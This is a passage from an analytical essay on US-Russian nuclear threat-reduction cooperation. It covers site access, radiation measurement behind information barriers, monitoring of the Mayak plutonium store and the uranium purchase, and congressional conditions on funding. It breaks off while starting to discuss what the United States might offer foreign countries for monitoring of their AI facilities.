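His complaint concerned the number of sites. The American requests for access at each site were easier to defend. Both departments said they needed to visit the perimeter, the entrances and the guards' buildings, but not the bunkers that held the warheads. In the weapons complex, the Energy Department asked for more, including confirmation of the type of material in a building, because its guidelines matched the level of protection to the type and quantity of material. Russia could still fairly have seen this as a request for information about its weapons.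 A statement that a building belonged in the highest category might have been enough to decide how to protect it.

Even modest requests met resistance, which Smith attributes to more than official secrecy. He describes the commander of a storage site, an officer in an elite corps, who learns that American experts are coming to help and are bound to find faults that his superiors will hear about. Russian officials also had grounds to fear espionage, since the press had reported that American intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover. Smith says that the United States had firmly decided not to collect intelligence through CTR. He says the general in charge of the 12th Main Directorate came to trust this, but Smith could not say whether Russia's security service did.

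In April 2002 Prime Minister Mikhail Kasyanov overruled the objections and let the Americans into four storage sites, and later six. The Americans could inspect each site only three times, and could see only the areas where they were paying for improvements. Smith observed that Russia had granted no more than US rules demanded. If he is right, those rules had the useful side effect of giving Russian leaders a clear minimum they could agree to.

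### What opened after 2003

The Pentagon and the Russian Ministry of Defence did not sign procedures for these visits until 21 February 2003. Their agreement covered only sites where the ministry asked for help. The Pentagon had already signed an $83 million contract for full upgrades at eight sites, expecting to gain access later.

A larger change came in February 2005, when Presidents Bush and Putin met in Bratislava and agreed to speed up work on nuclear security. Russia then offered access to 15 more warhead sites. The Pentagon took eight and the Energy Department seven, and both had finished by the end of 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service. Smith had argued two years earlier that such a decision could come only from the top of the Russian government, and the summit fits his view. But Washington also increased the programme's funding after Bratislava, so the presidents'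 involvement may not have been the only cause.

Parts of the weapons complex opened too. The Energy Department and Rosatom worked out substitutes for physical access, including remote video, so work could proceed at some buildings that American teams had been unable to enter. In June 2005 they agreed on a plan for 20 civilian and weapons sites, and the department later gained access to nearly all the buildings it covered. By the end of September 2006 the department described 92 of 124 buildings in the complex as "secured", but GAO found that 51 of these had received only the first stage of improvements. The new total also left out some closed sites and counted certain large buildings more than once, so it is not comparable with the 14 of 133 reported in 2003.

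Permission to install equipment did not guarantee permission to return. The Energy Department finished its work at one site in 1998, but Russia kept the department's staff out from 1999 until 2002. When they returned, they found the equipment in severe disrepair and spent about $800,000 fixing it. In early 2007, neither American department had an agreement for follow-up visits to 44 permanent warhead storage sites. The Arms Control Association reported that an agreement that year on maintaining the new systems covered sites with nuclear material but not the warhead sites.

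According to the Congressional Research Service's 2015 history, Russia did not give complete information about its biological weapons complex or full access to it. In the nuclear complex, the most important gap was at two sites where Russia assembles and dismantles warheads, which the Energy Department believed held hundreds of tonnes of weapons-usable material. In November 2004 the department tried to gain access by first showing senior Russian officials some of the most sensitive American sites, including Pantex in Texas, the only American plant that assembles and dismantles warheads. Rosatom would not allow a visit in return. The department then offered to help without entering the two sites, but Rosatom refused that too because it did not want American involvement there in any form.

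## Measuring weapons uranium and plutonium without exposing secrets

The United States could not watch Russia dismantle its warheads, so it looked for evidence in the plutonium and uranium that came out of them. It tied money to that evidence in two projects with Minatom. From 1992 it helped Russia design and build a storage facility for the material at Mayak, and in 1993 it agreed to buy the uranium. The purchase gave American monitors access to Russian plants for almost 18 years. The monitoring agreement for Mayak was still an unsigned draft when construction finished.

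### What a detector reveals

Each isotope of uranium and plutonium emits gamma rays at its own set of energies. A detector that sorts the rays by energy can therefore identify the isotopes inside a closed container.

For uranium the important number is the enrichment, the share that consists of uranium-235. Weapons uranium is about 90 per cent uranium-235 and power station fuel is usually under 5 per cent. A thick piece of uranium absorbs the rays from its own interior, so the detector in effect sees only a surface layer, and the amount of metal behind it makes no difference. The enrichment then follows from a comparison with a standard in the same kind of container:

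enrichment of sample = enrichment of standard × count rate of sample ÷ count rate of standard

If a 93 per cent standard gives 1,000 counts a second and the sample gives 968, the sample is 90 per cent enriched. The method is useful partly because it does not reveal the weight or shape of the piece.

The usual test for plutonium is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. The Pentagon accepted plutonium as suitable for the Mayak store if this ratio was no more than 1 to 10.

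A full gamma-ray spectrum contains far more than these numbers. In July 1989, Soviet and American scientists pointed a detector at a warhead on the Soviet cruiser Slava for 24 minutes. According to Hafemeister, they identified the uranium and plutonium, worked out that the uranium had been inside a reactor before enrichment, and picked up signs of iron in the missile's supports and of hydrogen, probably in the fuel and explosives. Direct observation reveals even more. In an American trial in the late 1960s, inspectors followed 40 real warheads and 32 fakes through dismantling with nothing hidden from them. The trial's report concluded that such access would expose classified information, but that redesigned buildings and equipment could protect it.

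An information barrier puts the detector and a small computer in a closed box. The computer compares the measurement with a threshold agreed by both sides, and the box shows only a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail. The monitor learns whether the plutonium is weapons-grade without seeing the spectrum.

The host fears that the box secretly stores the data, and the monitor fears that the host has rigged it to show green. Simple hardware helps because experts from both countries can examine it and test it on harmless samples that should pass or fail. If the engineers build several identical boxes, the monitor can choose one at random for the measurement and another to take home and dismantle. The threshold also has to stay fixed, because a monitor who could change it at will could halve the possible range of a secret value with each test, narrowing it to about a thousandth of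 the original range after ten tests.

Hafemeister reports that American and Russian laboratories jointly measured classified objects in the 1990s without releasing classified information. The two governments were much slower to agree on using such methods at Mayak.

### The store at Mayak

Russia asked for the storage facility because it lacked room for the material from its dismantled warheads. The two countries planned to share the cost equally, and the Pentagon capped its half at $275 million. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Mayak Fissile Material Storage Facility* (1998), Minatom could not get construction permits for its original site near Tomsk, and in 1994 it decided to stand the containers upright instead of laying them flat, which required extensive design changes.

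Russia then failed to pay its $275 million share. Christoff testified that by January 2003 the United States expected to spend $385 million on a smaller building, with one storage wing instead of two. The final figure was about $335 million, still well above the cap. A fixed-price contract can protect a payer from a builder's overruns, but not from a partner's failure to pay its half.

The Pentagon also had no promise about what Russia would put inside. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Construction Projects* (2003) notes that the wing had room for 25,344 containers, and that its designers had planned for 34 tonnes of plutonium and 268 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. But Russia was selling its surplus uranium to the United States under another American programme, which removed much of the need for the wing. The Pentagon's project plans had never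 listed this as a risk. In April 2003 Minatom wrote that it would store only 25 tonnes of plutonium, enough to fill 6,250 containers, a quarter of the capacity. As with the rocket fuel, the Pentagon had also failed to include one of the owners. The Ministry of Defence held nearly 40 per cent of the intended material and had not signed any agreement.

### The talks about proof

The Pentagon wanted confidence that the material had come from dismantled weapons, and that Russia would keep it safe and not put it back into weapons. Talks on adding these assurances to the building agreement began in October 1997. By August 1999, after seven rounds, the negotiators had agreed on procedures for safety and for preventing reuse. They never agreed on how to show where the material came from. The US National Security Council eventually dropped that aim and asked only for proof that the material was weapons-grade.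 By November 2003, after 17 rounds, the two sides still had not signed an agreement.

Confirming that the metal came from warheads was the hardest part because the best evidence is also the most secret. The plutonium core of a warhead, called a pit, has a shape and weight that reveal something about the weapon's design. Russia planned to recast its pits as plain two-kilogram balls and put two in each container. Monitors would have had to measure the pits before Russia recast them to confirm where the metal came from. Hafemeister reports that the Pentagon offered $650 million for a recasting and packaging plant, nearly twice the cost of the storage facility. Russia turned it down, probably to protect classified information.

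Russia also treated the exact ratio of plutonium isotopes as secret, and planned to mix plutonium from different stocks before anyone measured it. This was reasonable because mixing hides the composition of each batch, but a blend of weapons-grade batches still passes a weapons-grade test.

The weaker test could not confirm that Russia was dismantling warheads. But locking up 25 tonnes of plutonium reduced the supply available for new warheads by the same amount, wherever the plutonium came from.

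The draft terms were otherwise fairly generous. Hafemeister describes six American inspections a year, at which monitors could download the data Russian sensors recorded as each container arrived. Once a year they could choose up to 120 storage shafts at random, check the tags on the containers and scan one container from each shaft. If 1 per cent of the containers held something other than plutonium, and 120 scans amounted to a random sample, the chance of finding at least one such container would be 1 − 0.99^120, or about 70 per cent. If 5 per cent did, the chance would be more than 99 per cent.

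### Paying before the signature

In June 1997 a U.S. House committee warned that paying for the building without a formal agreement on transparency weakened the American position. Congress then barred new spending until the Secretary of Defense reported an agreement "incorporating the principle of transparency". He reported one in August 1999. His supporting report cited a January 1996 status report, in which the two sides had reaffirmed the need for such measures, and a protocol that it described as nearly complete. The protocol was still incomplete four years later, but funding had continued.

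By January 2003 the Pentagon had little left to withhold. The storage building was already 90 per cent complete, so Minatom officials saw no need to amend the agreement to specify what they would store. That June the Deputy Secretary of Defense threatened to suspend CTR aid to the ministry. The minister replied that the agreement's title, which mentioned material from destroyed weapons, already reflected Russia's responsibilities.

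The Department of Defense Inspector General concluded that the Pentagon would have been in a stronger position if it had settled transparency terms with Russia before spending the 1998 money. That is probably right for the inspections the two sides had nearly agreed on. It is less convincing for proof of where the material came from, because Russia had refused $650 million for a plant where the Americans might have sought that proof.

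Russia began loading the store in July 2006. NTI's *Mayak Production Association* says that the governments had by then resolved their disagreements over transparency, access and liability. It does not describe the terms, and observers at the time could not tell whether Russia had accepted monitoring or the United States had stopped asking for it. The umbrella agreement still gave the Americans a general right to examine the building and containers they had supplied, but not to measure the plutonium. There is no public evidence that they could scan any loaded container.

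NTI's *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (2024) reports that the store holds 25 tonnes of plutonium, which Russia has promised not to use in weapons, and describes it as being in pits. If the plutonium is literally in pits, Russia never recast the metal, and monitors could hardly have measured it without an information barrier.

### The uranium purchase

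The purchase was a commercial deal that included monitoring. Under the agreement of 18 February 1993, the United States would buy power station fuel made from 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium over 20 years. Russia would make the fuel by mixing each tonne with about 30 tonnes of uranium enriched to 1.5 per cent. Both sides first expected Russia to earn about $12 billion. By 2002 the estimate was $8 billion, because prices had fallen and Russia was taking back natural uranium instead of part of the payment.

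A Russian state company, Tenex, sold the fuel to the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which the American government owned until 1998. USEC paid Russia as the deliveries arrived, at a starting price of $82.10 per unit of enrichment work, according to *Energy from Bombs* (Timbie 2004), and resold the fuel to power companies. Electricity customers therefore paid much of the cost, while taxpayers paid for the Mayak store.

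The monitoring was relatively informal. *HEU Transparency Program*, a paper about the American office at one of the plants, explains that the drafters wanted to avoid the rigid verification procedures of earlier treaties. Details went into technical annexes for each plant, which a joint committee could revise.

### Following the metal through the plants

Benton, Thomas and colleagues (1999), in *U.S. Transparency Monitoring under the U.S./Russian HEU Purchase Agreement*, set out what the monitors did at each stage.

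| Stage | What the Russian plant did | What the American monitors did |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Received warhead parts in sealed containers | Recorded serial numbers and confirmed through the container wall that highly enriched uranium was inside |
| Cutting | Moved each part to a workshop container and cut it into shavings | Checked that the workshop container was empty before the transfer and held uranium afterwards, then measured the shavings |
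| Burning | Burned the shavings to an oxide and purified it | Watched the loading, sealed the cabinet while the metal burned and measured the oxide |
| Shipping | Sent the oxide to other plants or workshops | Recorded weights and put American seals on containers chosen at random |
| Conversion | Turned the oxide into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when heated | Watched the loading and measured the filled cylinders |
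| Blending | Mixed this gas with the 1.5 per cent uranium | Recorded gas pressures to calculate the flow, and sealed the plates that controlled it |
| Filling | Filled the cylinders for export | Watched the filling and weighing |

The monitors also copied the plants' accounting documents and took them home to compare with what they had seen.

Russia did not let American monitors watch the weapon parts being cut into shavings, because the shape of the parts was secret. In 1999 American officials were still proposing that the plants shroud each part so that monitors could be in the room. In the meantime, the monitors measured the uranium just before and just after the cutting. A dishonest plant could have kept the part and supplied shavings from elsewhere, but those shavings would still have had to be highly enriched, so Russia would have given up as much weapons uranium as it kept.

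From 1997 the monitors used a portable American detector with a laptop and took 2,500 to 3,000 measurements a year, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013). GAO found in 1999 that Russian technicians operated the equipment while the American monitors watched, because the Americans were not certified to work in Russian plants. The rules allowed the Americans to measure only the concentration of uranium-235, which protected some of the information the Slava experiment had exposed, such as the uranium's history in a reactor.

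### Checking the blend

Blending was the step that made the uranium useless for weapons, so the Americans wanted to monitor it continuously. Their laboratories built equipment that measured enrichment and flow in three pipes carrying the weapons uranium, the 1.5 per cent uranium and the finished fuel.

The measurements check one another because the uranium-235 going in must equal the uranium-235 coming out:

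product enrichment = (flow A × enrichment A + flow B × enrichment B) ÷ (flow A + flow B)

Suppose a plant blends one kilogram an hour of 90 per cent uranium with 30 kilograms an hour at 1.5 per cent. The product is (0.90 + 0.45) ÷ 31, or about 4.4 per cent. Now suppose the plant keeps its weapons uranium and secretly feeds in 20 per cent uranium instead. To make the same product, it can add only about 5.5 kilograms of the 1.5 per cent uranium to each kilogram of the 20 per cent, rather than 30. The enrichment meter should catch this directly. Even if someone had tampered with that meter, the flow meters would show the wrong proportions. The flow meters only had to be accurate to within 20 per cent, which is enough to tell 5.5 from 30.

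### Visits in both directions

American monitors, whom the Energy Department picked from a list of 100 people, could visit each of the four Russian sites up to six times a year, for up to five days at a time, with 30 working days' notice. In August 1996 the department opened a permanent office at Novouralsk, where two to four monitors usually worked and could enter the plant every day. The Americans had made 50 visits by March 1999. A government statement from the programme's last years, carried in the Los Alamos Daily Post's *US-Russia Partnership Reaches Key Milestone in Converting Russian Nuclear Weapons*, gives a total of 359.

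Russia could send monitors to an enrichment plant and several fuel factories in the United States to confirm that the fuel went to power stations and that nobody enriched it again for American weapons. It made seven such visits from 1996 to 1998. Thomas (2013), in *Update on HEU Downblending in Russia*, expected deliveries to the American factories, and so the monitoring there, to continue into 2015, after the work in Russia had ended.

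### The early gaps

GAO's 1999 review found the monitoring had started late. Of the 1,487 tonnes of fuel Russia delivered from 1995 to 1998, 496 tonnes left before the measures were in place at the plants involved. Those 496 tonnes, about a third of the total, were made from roughly 17 tonnes of weapons uranium and included every delivery in 1995. The State and Energy departments said this was deliberate, because they wanted the uranium out of Russia quickly and wanted Russia to start earning money while the negotiators worked out the details. The choice was defensible for a country worried about theft, but the Americans could never check those deliveries afterwards.

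Before the continuous equipment arrived at Novouralsk, monitors could ask for samples from the pipes only four times a year. The 11 samples they had by October 1998 all showed weapons-grade uranium going into the blend, but they were little evidence of what happened on other days. Russian licensing rules, and worries about how the Americans would use the data, helped delay the equipment for two years. In 1999 it was installed in one of the three blending plants and was not yet in routine use. American officials told GAO they were confident about the blending they had seen, but would not be highly confident about all of it until the equipment was running at every plant.

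GAO also criticised how the American side handled records. USEC had documents on every cylinder of fuel but gave them to the Energy Department only on request. After GAO raised this, the department began asking for them every month. The checks led the United States to refuse at least one cylinder, in 1997, because it did not meet the terms of the agreement. USEC later bought that cylinder under a separate contract.

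The largest gap in the equipment took years to close. *Highly Enriched Uranium Transparency Program*, the programme's fact sheet, records that the third blending monitor began operating at Seversk in fiscal year 2005, nine years after Russia agreed to the idea of continuous monitoring.

The last fuel reached the United States in December 2013. Oak Ridge Today gave the usual summary, that the 500 tonnes of uranium had come from roughly 20,000 warheads. That number is an estimate that assumes 25 kilograms per warhead, and no monitor counted the warheads. The Americans had no access to the dismantling plants, and the blending equipment could not detect whether uranium had ever been in a weapon. Their evidence of the uranium's origin came mainly from the sealed containers of warhead parts. This was still more evidence than they are known to have obtained at Mayak.

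### Why the purchase obtained steadier monitoring

Payment explains part of the difference. In October 1996 Minatom agreed to much stronger monitoring in return for an advance of $100 million against future deliveries. The deal let the Americans use the portable detectors, enter the rooms where the sealed containers arrived, and install the blending equipment. By February 1998, according to the Energy Department, Russia had carried out 95 per cent of the measures linked to the advance. USEC expected to buy the uranium anyway, so the real cost was the interest on the advance, which would be about $12 million at an illustrative 6 per cent over two years.

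Regular revenue alone did less to secure monitoring. Russia earned money from the 1995 deliveries without any monitoring, and the advance did not prevent the two-year delay at Novouralsk. Russia could also withhold deliveries. Tenex suspended them from August 1998 to March 1999, partly because Russia was not receiving payment for the natural uranium component, about a third of the fuel's value. GAO reported in 2000 that dissatisfaction with revenue had contributed to five delays. The prospect of future sales kept both sides in the arrangement, but the Americans got better monitoring when they asked for specific measures in exchange for a specific payment.

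Access under the purchase also depended on how sensitive the material was. It varied greatly between stages, even though the ministry, the buyer and the right to return visits stayed the same. Monitors could go every day to a plant that handled uranium as a gas, which has no secret shape. They could measure warhead parts only inside containers, could not watch them being cut, and could not enter the dismantling plants at all. Minatom officials told GAO that access to dismantling would need a separate arms control agreement.

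Sensitivity is a less certain explanation for the trouble over the plutonium store. Secrecy about the place cannot have been the main obstacle, because from 1998 American uranium monitors regularly visited another part of the Mayak complex, in the same closed city. Russia's refusal to reveal the plutonium's isotope ratio is consistent with sensitivity about the material itself. But the United States also paid for the two projects differently, and nobody tried buying plutonium on the same terms as the uranium.

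There is much less evidence that reciprocal visits made the arrangement work. Russia's seven visits to American plants probably made the monitoring easier to defend in Moscow, and Hafemeister recommends as much symmetry as possible. But Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin planned in 1995 for their countries to monitor each other's stores, and the plan was never carried out. The visits may have helped without being the reason the arrangement worked.

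Hafemeister attributes the faster progress with uranium to the fact that diluted uranium is a valuable fuel, while plutonium fuel is very costly to produce. The uranium also left Russia after the plants diluted it, so the Americans could test it at home and didn't need to monitor it in Russia indefinitely. The plutonium stayed at Mayak and brought in no money. The main payment offered was the building, and the Pentagon spent most of the money for it before it had a signed right to measure anything inside.

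## Keeping the arrangement going after the recipient recovers

By the time the Pentagon had nearly finished the storage facility at Mayak, Minatom had little reason to concede anything more. Russia also needed the rest of the programme less as it recovered. But the first serious interruption came from Washington, because Congress had made the funding depend on a yearly statement about Russia's conduct.

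### The yearly certification

Under the 1991 Act, the President had to certify every year that each recipient was "committed to" the law's six conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service, this loose wording let President Clinton rely on what Russian leaders said as well as on what Russia did. His officials doubted that Russia was complying with its agreements on chemical and biological weapons, but they pointed to its progress under START and to President Yeltsin's promises to settle the other questions. To show that Russia was not putting old warhead material into new warheads, they cited its sale of 500 tonnes of uranium. The sale was thin evidence, because US officials did not know what Russia was doing with the rest of its uranium.

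According to *25 Years of Nuclear Security Cooperation* (Budjeryn, Saradzhyan and Tobey, 2017), the practice dates from the programme's first weeks. Pentagon lawyer Jack Beard proposed it in December 1991 as a way to meet the requirement, and the executive branch followed it for years. Clinton withdrew the certification only from Belarus, for the 1998 fiscal year, because of its human rights abuses. By then President Alexander Lukashenko had become much less cooperative, and CTR's projects there collapsed in 1997 anyway.

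Some members of Congress wanted to delete the words "committed to", so that the President would have to certify that Russia was actually complying. Others wanted to tie the aid to Russia's war in Chechnya, its planned missile sales to China and its dealings with Iran and Iraq. Their opponents replied that about $400 million a year was too little to buy influence over such things, and that Russia would probably give up the aid and keep both its policies and its old missiles.

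### The 2002 suspension

President George W. Bush read the law more strictly. In early April 2002 his administration told Moscow that he could not certify Russia's compliance with the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. According to *Bush Refuses to Certify Russian Chem-Bio Compliance* (Bleek, 2002), American officials thought that Russia could still make biological weapons. They complained that Russia gave them little access to its military biological sites, kept veterans of the Soviet weapons programme in important defence posts and had not agreed to high-level talks on the subject. They also suspected that Russia had not declared all its chemical weapons, and they were dissatisfied with its plan for destroying them.

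The Clinton administration had certified Russia every year despite similar concerns, so the reading of the law had changed more than the evidence. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Congress Urges Urgent US Action on Russian CW Destruction* (2002) reprints an exchange from a July hearing in which Senator Joseph Biden made this point to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. Biden said that the President had to certify only that Russia was committed to complying. Rumsfeld answered that the Secretary of State could not recommend certifying something he did not believe. Biden had the better reading of the text, but Rumsfeld's stricter standard at least avoided certifying Russia regardless of the evidence, which would give the recipient no reason to change.

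The Defense and State departments could still spend money they had already committed but could not start new work, so more projects stopped as contracts ran out. The Energy Department's programmes had no such condition and continued. The environmental organisation Bellona (2002) reported that the decision shut down nearly a third of the Pentagon's CTR activities in Russia.

The administration did not want this result and asked Congress for permission to waive the requirement. On 7 August, Bush signed a waiver that released more than $300 million (Boyd, 2002, *Bush Signs Waiver, Freeing Threat Reduction Funding*). It expired on 30 September, and new work stopped again until he signed another in January 2003. Digges (2003) counts eight months in total without new contracts, but the total is nearly ten if counted from 20 January 2002, a year after Clinton's last certification. Digges also reports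 that senior Pentagon officials opposed any waiver, while the National Security Advisor, Condoleezza Rice, telephoned members of Congress to ask for a permanent one.

The Russian Foreign Ministry said that Russia had complied with both treaties and that Washington had offered no "concrete facts" to show otherwise. It wanted the Americans to raise their questions through the treaties' consultations.

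### Whether the conditions changed anything

The suspension did not get Washington the disclosures it wanted. In 2004, Lugar wrote in *Eliminating the Obstacles to Nunn-Lugar* that four military biological sites still refused to cooperate and that the two governments still disagreed over Russia's chemical declaration. Washington had resumed the aid by then, and Russian officials had learned that it would do so without getting what it had asked for. That must have weakened any later threat to stop the aid.

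A second set of conditions had more mixed results. Congress had refused to pay for building the chemical weapons destruction plant at Shchuch'ye in the 2000 and 2001 fiscal years, and then attached six requirements to any further money. Lugar gives their status in January 2004:

| Requirement | Status |
|---|---|
| Russia allocates at least $25 million a year to destroying chemical weapons | Met |
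| A Russian law provides for destroying all nerve agent at a single site | Met |
| Russia agrees to destroy or convert its nerve agent factories | Met |
| Other countries commit to paying for the surrounding infrastructure | Met |
| Russia has a practical plan for destroying the nerve agent | Promised by March |
| Russia gives full and accurate information about its stockpile | In dispute |

Russia could meet most of these requirements with money, a law or a plan, and each step brought it closer to a plant it wanted. But the disputed requirement involved closed sites, which Russia said held no chemical weapons or never had. Russia could satisfy the Americans that this was true only by letting them in, which would have exposed a violation if it was false.

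The conditions may deserve some credit for the results in the first five rows, but the chemical weapons treaty already obliged Russia to destroy its stockpile, and other governments were offering to help pay. It is more certain that the conditions caused delay. *U.S. Funds Released for Shchuch'ye* (Kucia, 2002) reports that Congress waited until October 2002 to let the President release money withheld since the 2000 fiscal year. At the time, Lugar hoped that the plant would start destroying nerve agent in 2007, but it did not open until May 2009.

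This suggests that a payer should tie its conditions to the project it is funding. An agency that wants a destruction plant can press its own government for a budget or a law. It has much less power over another ministry's laboratory secrets, and cutting off its funding over those secrets punishes officials who are already cooperating.

Congress slowly reached a similar view. In July 2005 the Senate voted 78 to 19 to abolish the general restrictions, but the House did not agree. That December, according to the Arms Control Association's *President Gains Permanent CTR Waiver Power*, Congress instead gave the President a permanent right to waive them each year if he explained why. Congress abolished the certification requirement in 2007.

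### Russia lets the umbrella agreement expire

Russia had already begun to leave some of the smaller programmes. In July 2011 it told the United States that it was withdrawing from the agreement that set up the Moscow centre for paying weapons scientists. The centre had distributed more than $1 billion since 1994. A joint project to track Russian warhead containers around the clock had ended in 2007 as relations worsened.

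In mid-2012 the United States gave Russia a draft extension of the umbrella agreement that kept most of the 1992 terms. On 9 October Russia announced that it did not want to extend the agreement. It did not have to withdraw, because the agreement would expire the following June. An expired agreement can be renewed if both sides still want the work. The United States and Kazakhstan renewed their umbrella agreement in July 2002, after it had lapsed at the end of 2000.

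The usual explanations for Russia's decision come from American accounts. The Congressional Research Service cites observers who thought that Russia could now pay for much of the work itself and was more than willing to. It adds that Russian officials seemed unwilling to let American contractors into sensitive military sites, even if refusing cost them the aid. William Tobey, a senior official in the Energy Department's nonproliferation programme from 2006 to 2009, writes in his foreword to the timeline by Budjeryn and colleagues that the two countries needed to replace a relationship between donor and recipient with "a partnership of equals".

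All three explanations are plausible. Russia's recovery resembles the bargaining model's example of a recipient that grows richer. The Americans also had less to offer because they had finished many of the projects. An agreement that gave American officials immunity and inspection rights, with no matching rights for Russians, probably looked more humiliating in 2012 than it had when Russia was desperate.

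The replacement for the umbrella agreement suggests that secrecy at military sites mattered more to Russia than money or pride. On 14 June 2013 the two governments signed a protocol under a 2003 agreement that several European countries already used for nuclear clean-up in Russia. It protected American contractors from liability and tax, much as the umbrella agreement had. Russia was still willing to accept American help, and to grant privileges in return, in work such as securing nuclear material, converting research reactors and dismantling submarines. But its Ministry of Defence took no part, which ended American help with destroying missiles and guarding warheads. Joint work on destroying chemical weapons also stopped. If money or pride had been the only problem, Russia would have had less reason to keep the civilian work, although using a European framework may also have made the help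 look less like American aid.

The civilian work lasted another 18 months. After Russia seized Crimea in March 2014, the United States suspended several joint working groups, but the Energy Department and Rosatom continued their existing projects. The House of Representatives passed a bill that would have withheld funding until Russian forces left Ukraine and Russia complied with two arms control treaties, but Congress dropped those conditions from the final law. In November, Russia told the United States that it would approve no new nuclear security projects for 2015, and on 16 December it ended the protocol and stopped cooperating at most sites.

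Tobey accepts that the programme needed changing, partly because Russia's security had improved so much, but he thinks ending it left both countries less safe. He points to corruption at Russian nuclear facilities and about two dozen seizures of stolen weapons-grade material worldwide over about as many years. These are reasonable grounds for worry, though Tobey had helped run the programme. They don't show how much a few more years of American help would have achieved.

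### The plutonium disposal agreement

The Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement took longer to fail. Russia and the United States signed it in September 2000, and each promised to dispose of at least 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium. American officials said the combined total was enough for about 17,000 weapons. The United States originally planned to turn the plutonium into fuel for nuclear power stations.

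Paying for disposal was the first difficulty. *Reshaping U.S.–Russian Threat Reduction* (2002), from the Carnegie Endowment and RANSAC, listed it among the tasks that needed more money and said there was no clear plan for providing it. In June 2002 the Group of Eight industrial countries had promised up to $20 billion over ten years for threat reduction, half of it from the United States. The paper described this as one possible source, along with cancelling Russian debt in exchange for the work, but the other governments had so far identified only limited funds.

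The two countries amended the agreement in 2010, and it entered into force in July 2011. Rosatom formally opened a plant for making the fuel in September 2015. The United States had started building its own in South Carolina in 2007, but the project ran into repeated problems. Washington switched to a plan to dilute the plutonium and bury it in New Mexico, and abandoned the fuel plant in 2019.

The change of method mattered because burning plutonium in a reactor alters its isotopes and leaves it mixed with intensely radioactive waste. But diluted plutonium keeps its weapons-grade isotopes, and its owner could in principle separate it again. Russia complained that the Americans had switched methods without its consent.

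When President Putin suspended the plutonium agreement on 3 October 2016, he also cited a "radically changed environment" and hostile American actions that threatened strategic stability. The complaint about how the Americans disposed of their plutonium had substance, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Two days later the Russian government suspended a separate agreement on nuclear research and ended another on converting six Russian reactors to safer fuel, and neither depended on the disposal method. A lack of foreign money does not explain the suspension well either, because Russia already had its fuel plant.

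The agreement formally ended nine years later. According to Nuclear News' *Russia withdraws from 25-year-old weapons-grade plutonium agreement* (2025), the lower house of the Russian parliament voted on 8 October 2025 to withdraw. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov cited American sanctions, support for Ukraine and NATO expansion as further reasons. Putin signed the law on 27 October, ending what The Moscow Times' *Putin Terminates Plutonium Disposal Agreement With U.S* called an "already defunct" agreement.

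American policy has since changed again, with a Trump administration plan to give 19.7 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium to private companies. Campaign groups demanded an environmental review of the plan in September 2026, in a statement carried by nuclear-news' *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026). Russia can no longer use the agreement to object to the plan.

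The uranium purchase was completed, and Russia diluted the uranium over the course of the deal. The plutonium agreement postponed most of the irreversible work until each country had built an expensive plant, and relations broke down before that work was done.

### What lasted and what stopped

The missiles, bombers and submarines that Russia cut up with American help are gone, and so is the uranium it diluted. Russia also shut down its last three reactors for making weapons plutonium between 2008 and 2010, after the United States built a coal-fired plant to replace the heat and electricity from two of them. None of this depended on good relations afterwards. But these steps removed only particular weapons and materials, and Russia remained free to build new missiles within its treaty limits.

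Some results are less permanent than they look. Lugar's 2004 scorecard opens with 6,282 warheads "separated from missiles", but a country can reverse that step if it keeps the warhead and a suitable missile. The scorecard also includes Russia's declared chemical weapons, which were still awaiting destruction. The American programme to remove highly enriched uranium from research reactors made sites in Poland, Hungary, Vietnam and elsewhere permanently safer, but much of that uranium went to Russia, where its safety depends on Russian guards.

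The alarms and fences in Russia fall somewhere in between. The two countries had improved security at nearly 150 Russian sites and put radiation detectors at 383 border crossings. The equipment remained when the agreements ended, and Russia has its own reasons to maintain it. But the Energy Department once returned to a site after only three years away and found its equipment in severe disrepair. Since 2014, American officials have had no regular visits to check whether this has happened again.

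Nothing the Americans gained from earlier visits could replace a new one. Their remaining right to examine their aid and its records had expired by June 2016. They kept their old reports, but these describe buildings, equipment and procedures as they were at the time and become less reliable every year.

### Paying for acts and paying for access

A payer can buy an act that the recipient cannot undo, or it can buy access for as long as the recipient allows it. The better purchase depends partly on how long the access is likely to last. Suppose, with invented values, that the same money would buy either the destruction of some missiles, worth 150 to the payer, or access worth 20 a year. If the chance that access ends in any given year is q, it lasts 1/q years on average, so

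expected value of access = 20/q

If access has a 10 per cent chance of ending each year, it is worth 200 and is the better purchase. At 20 per cent, it is worth only 100. The two purchases are worth the same at about 13 per cent. A payer that expects a poor recipient to recover, or a friendly government to fall, should therefore spend more on acts it can complete quickly.

The payer will often need both an irreversible act and continuing access. It needs some access to confirm the act, and more to learn whether the recipient is replacing what it destroyed. It can pay for the act once, on completion, as the Pentagon did with submarines. It should pay for access in instalments, after each period of visits, so that it loses little if the visits stop. CTR mostly paid for projects, and access came with the work, so the host had less to lose by refusing visits once a project ended.

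Instalments work only if the recipient still wants them. A government that has recovered may not care about another grant, but it might still value sales revenue, technology it cannot easily buy, or inspections of the payer's own sites. The uranium purchase gave the recipient both revenue and visits to the payer's sites. It outlived the umbrella agreement, although it was already close to its planned end.

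The payer can also prepare for the agreement's end while relations are good. Automatic renewal would keep an agreement from lapsing through neglect, but it probably would not have saved this one, since Russia announced its decision eight months ahead. A second agreement with a different ministry is more useful, and here it allowed civilian work to continue for another 18 months. The payer could also reserve part of its last payment for a final joint inspection, a complete set of records, and enough spare parts and training for the recipient to maintain the equipment alone.

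## Choosing what to offer for sight of AI facilities

In 1992 Russia could not afford to guard its own weapons, so it badly needed American money. China, the rival whose AI facilities the United States has most reason to watch, can pay for its own data centres and is building its own chip industry, so an American offer would have to include something China cannot easily get elsewhere. The United States might also want to monitor data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, which import American chips and probably have less to hide from Washington.

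How much the payer must offer depends on what it asks to see. Confirming that imported chips are still at a declared address reveals little about the host. A count of every AI chip in the country would reveal far more, and records of what those chips were used to train could expose military work and companies' trade secrets.

### Cash

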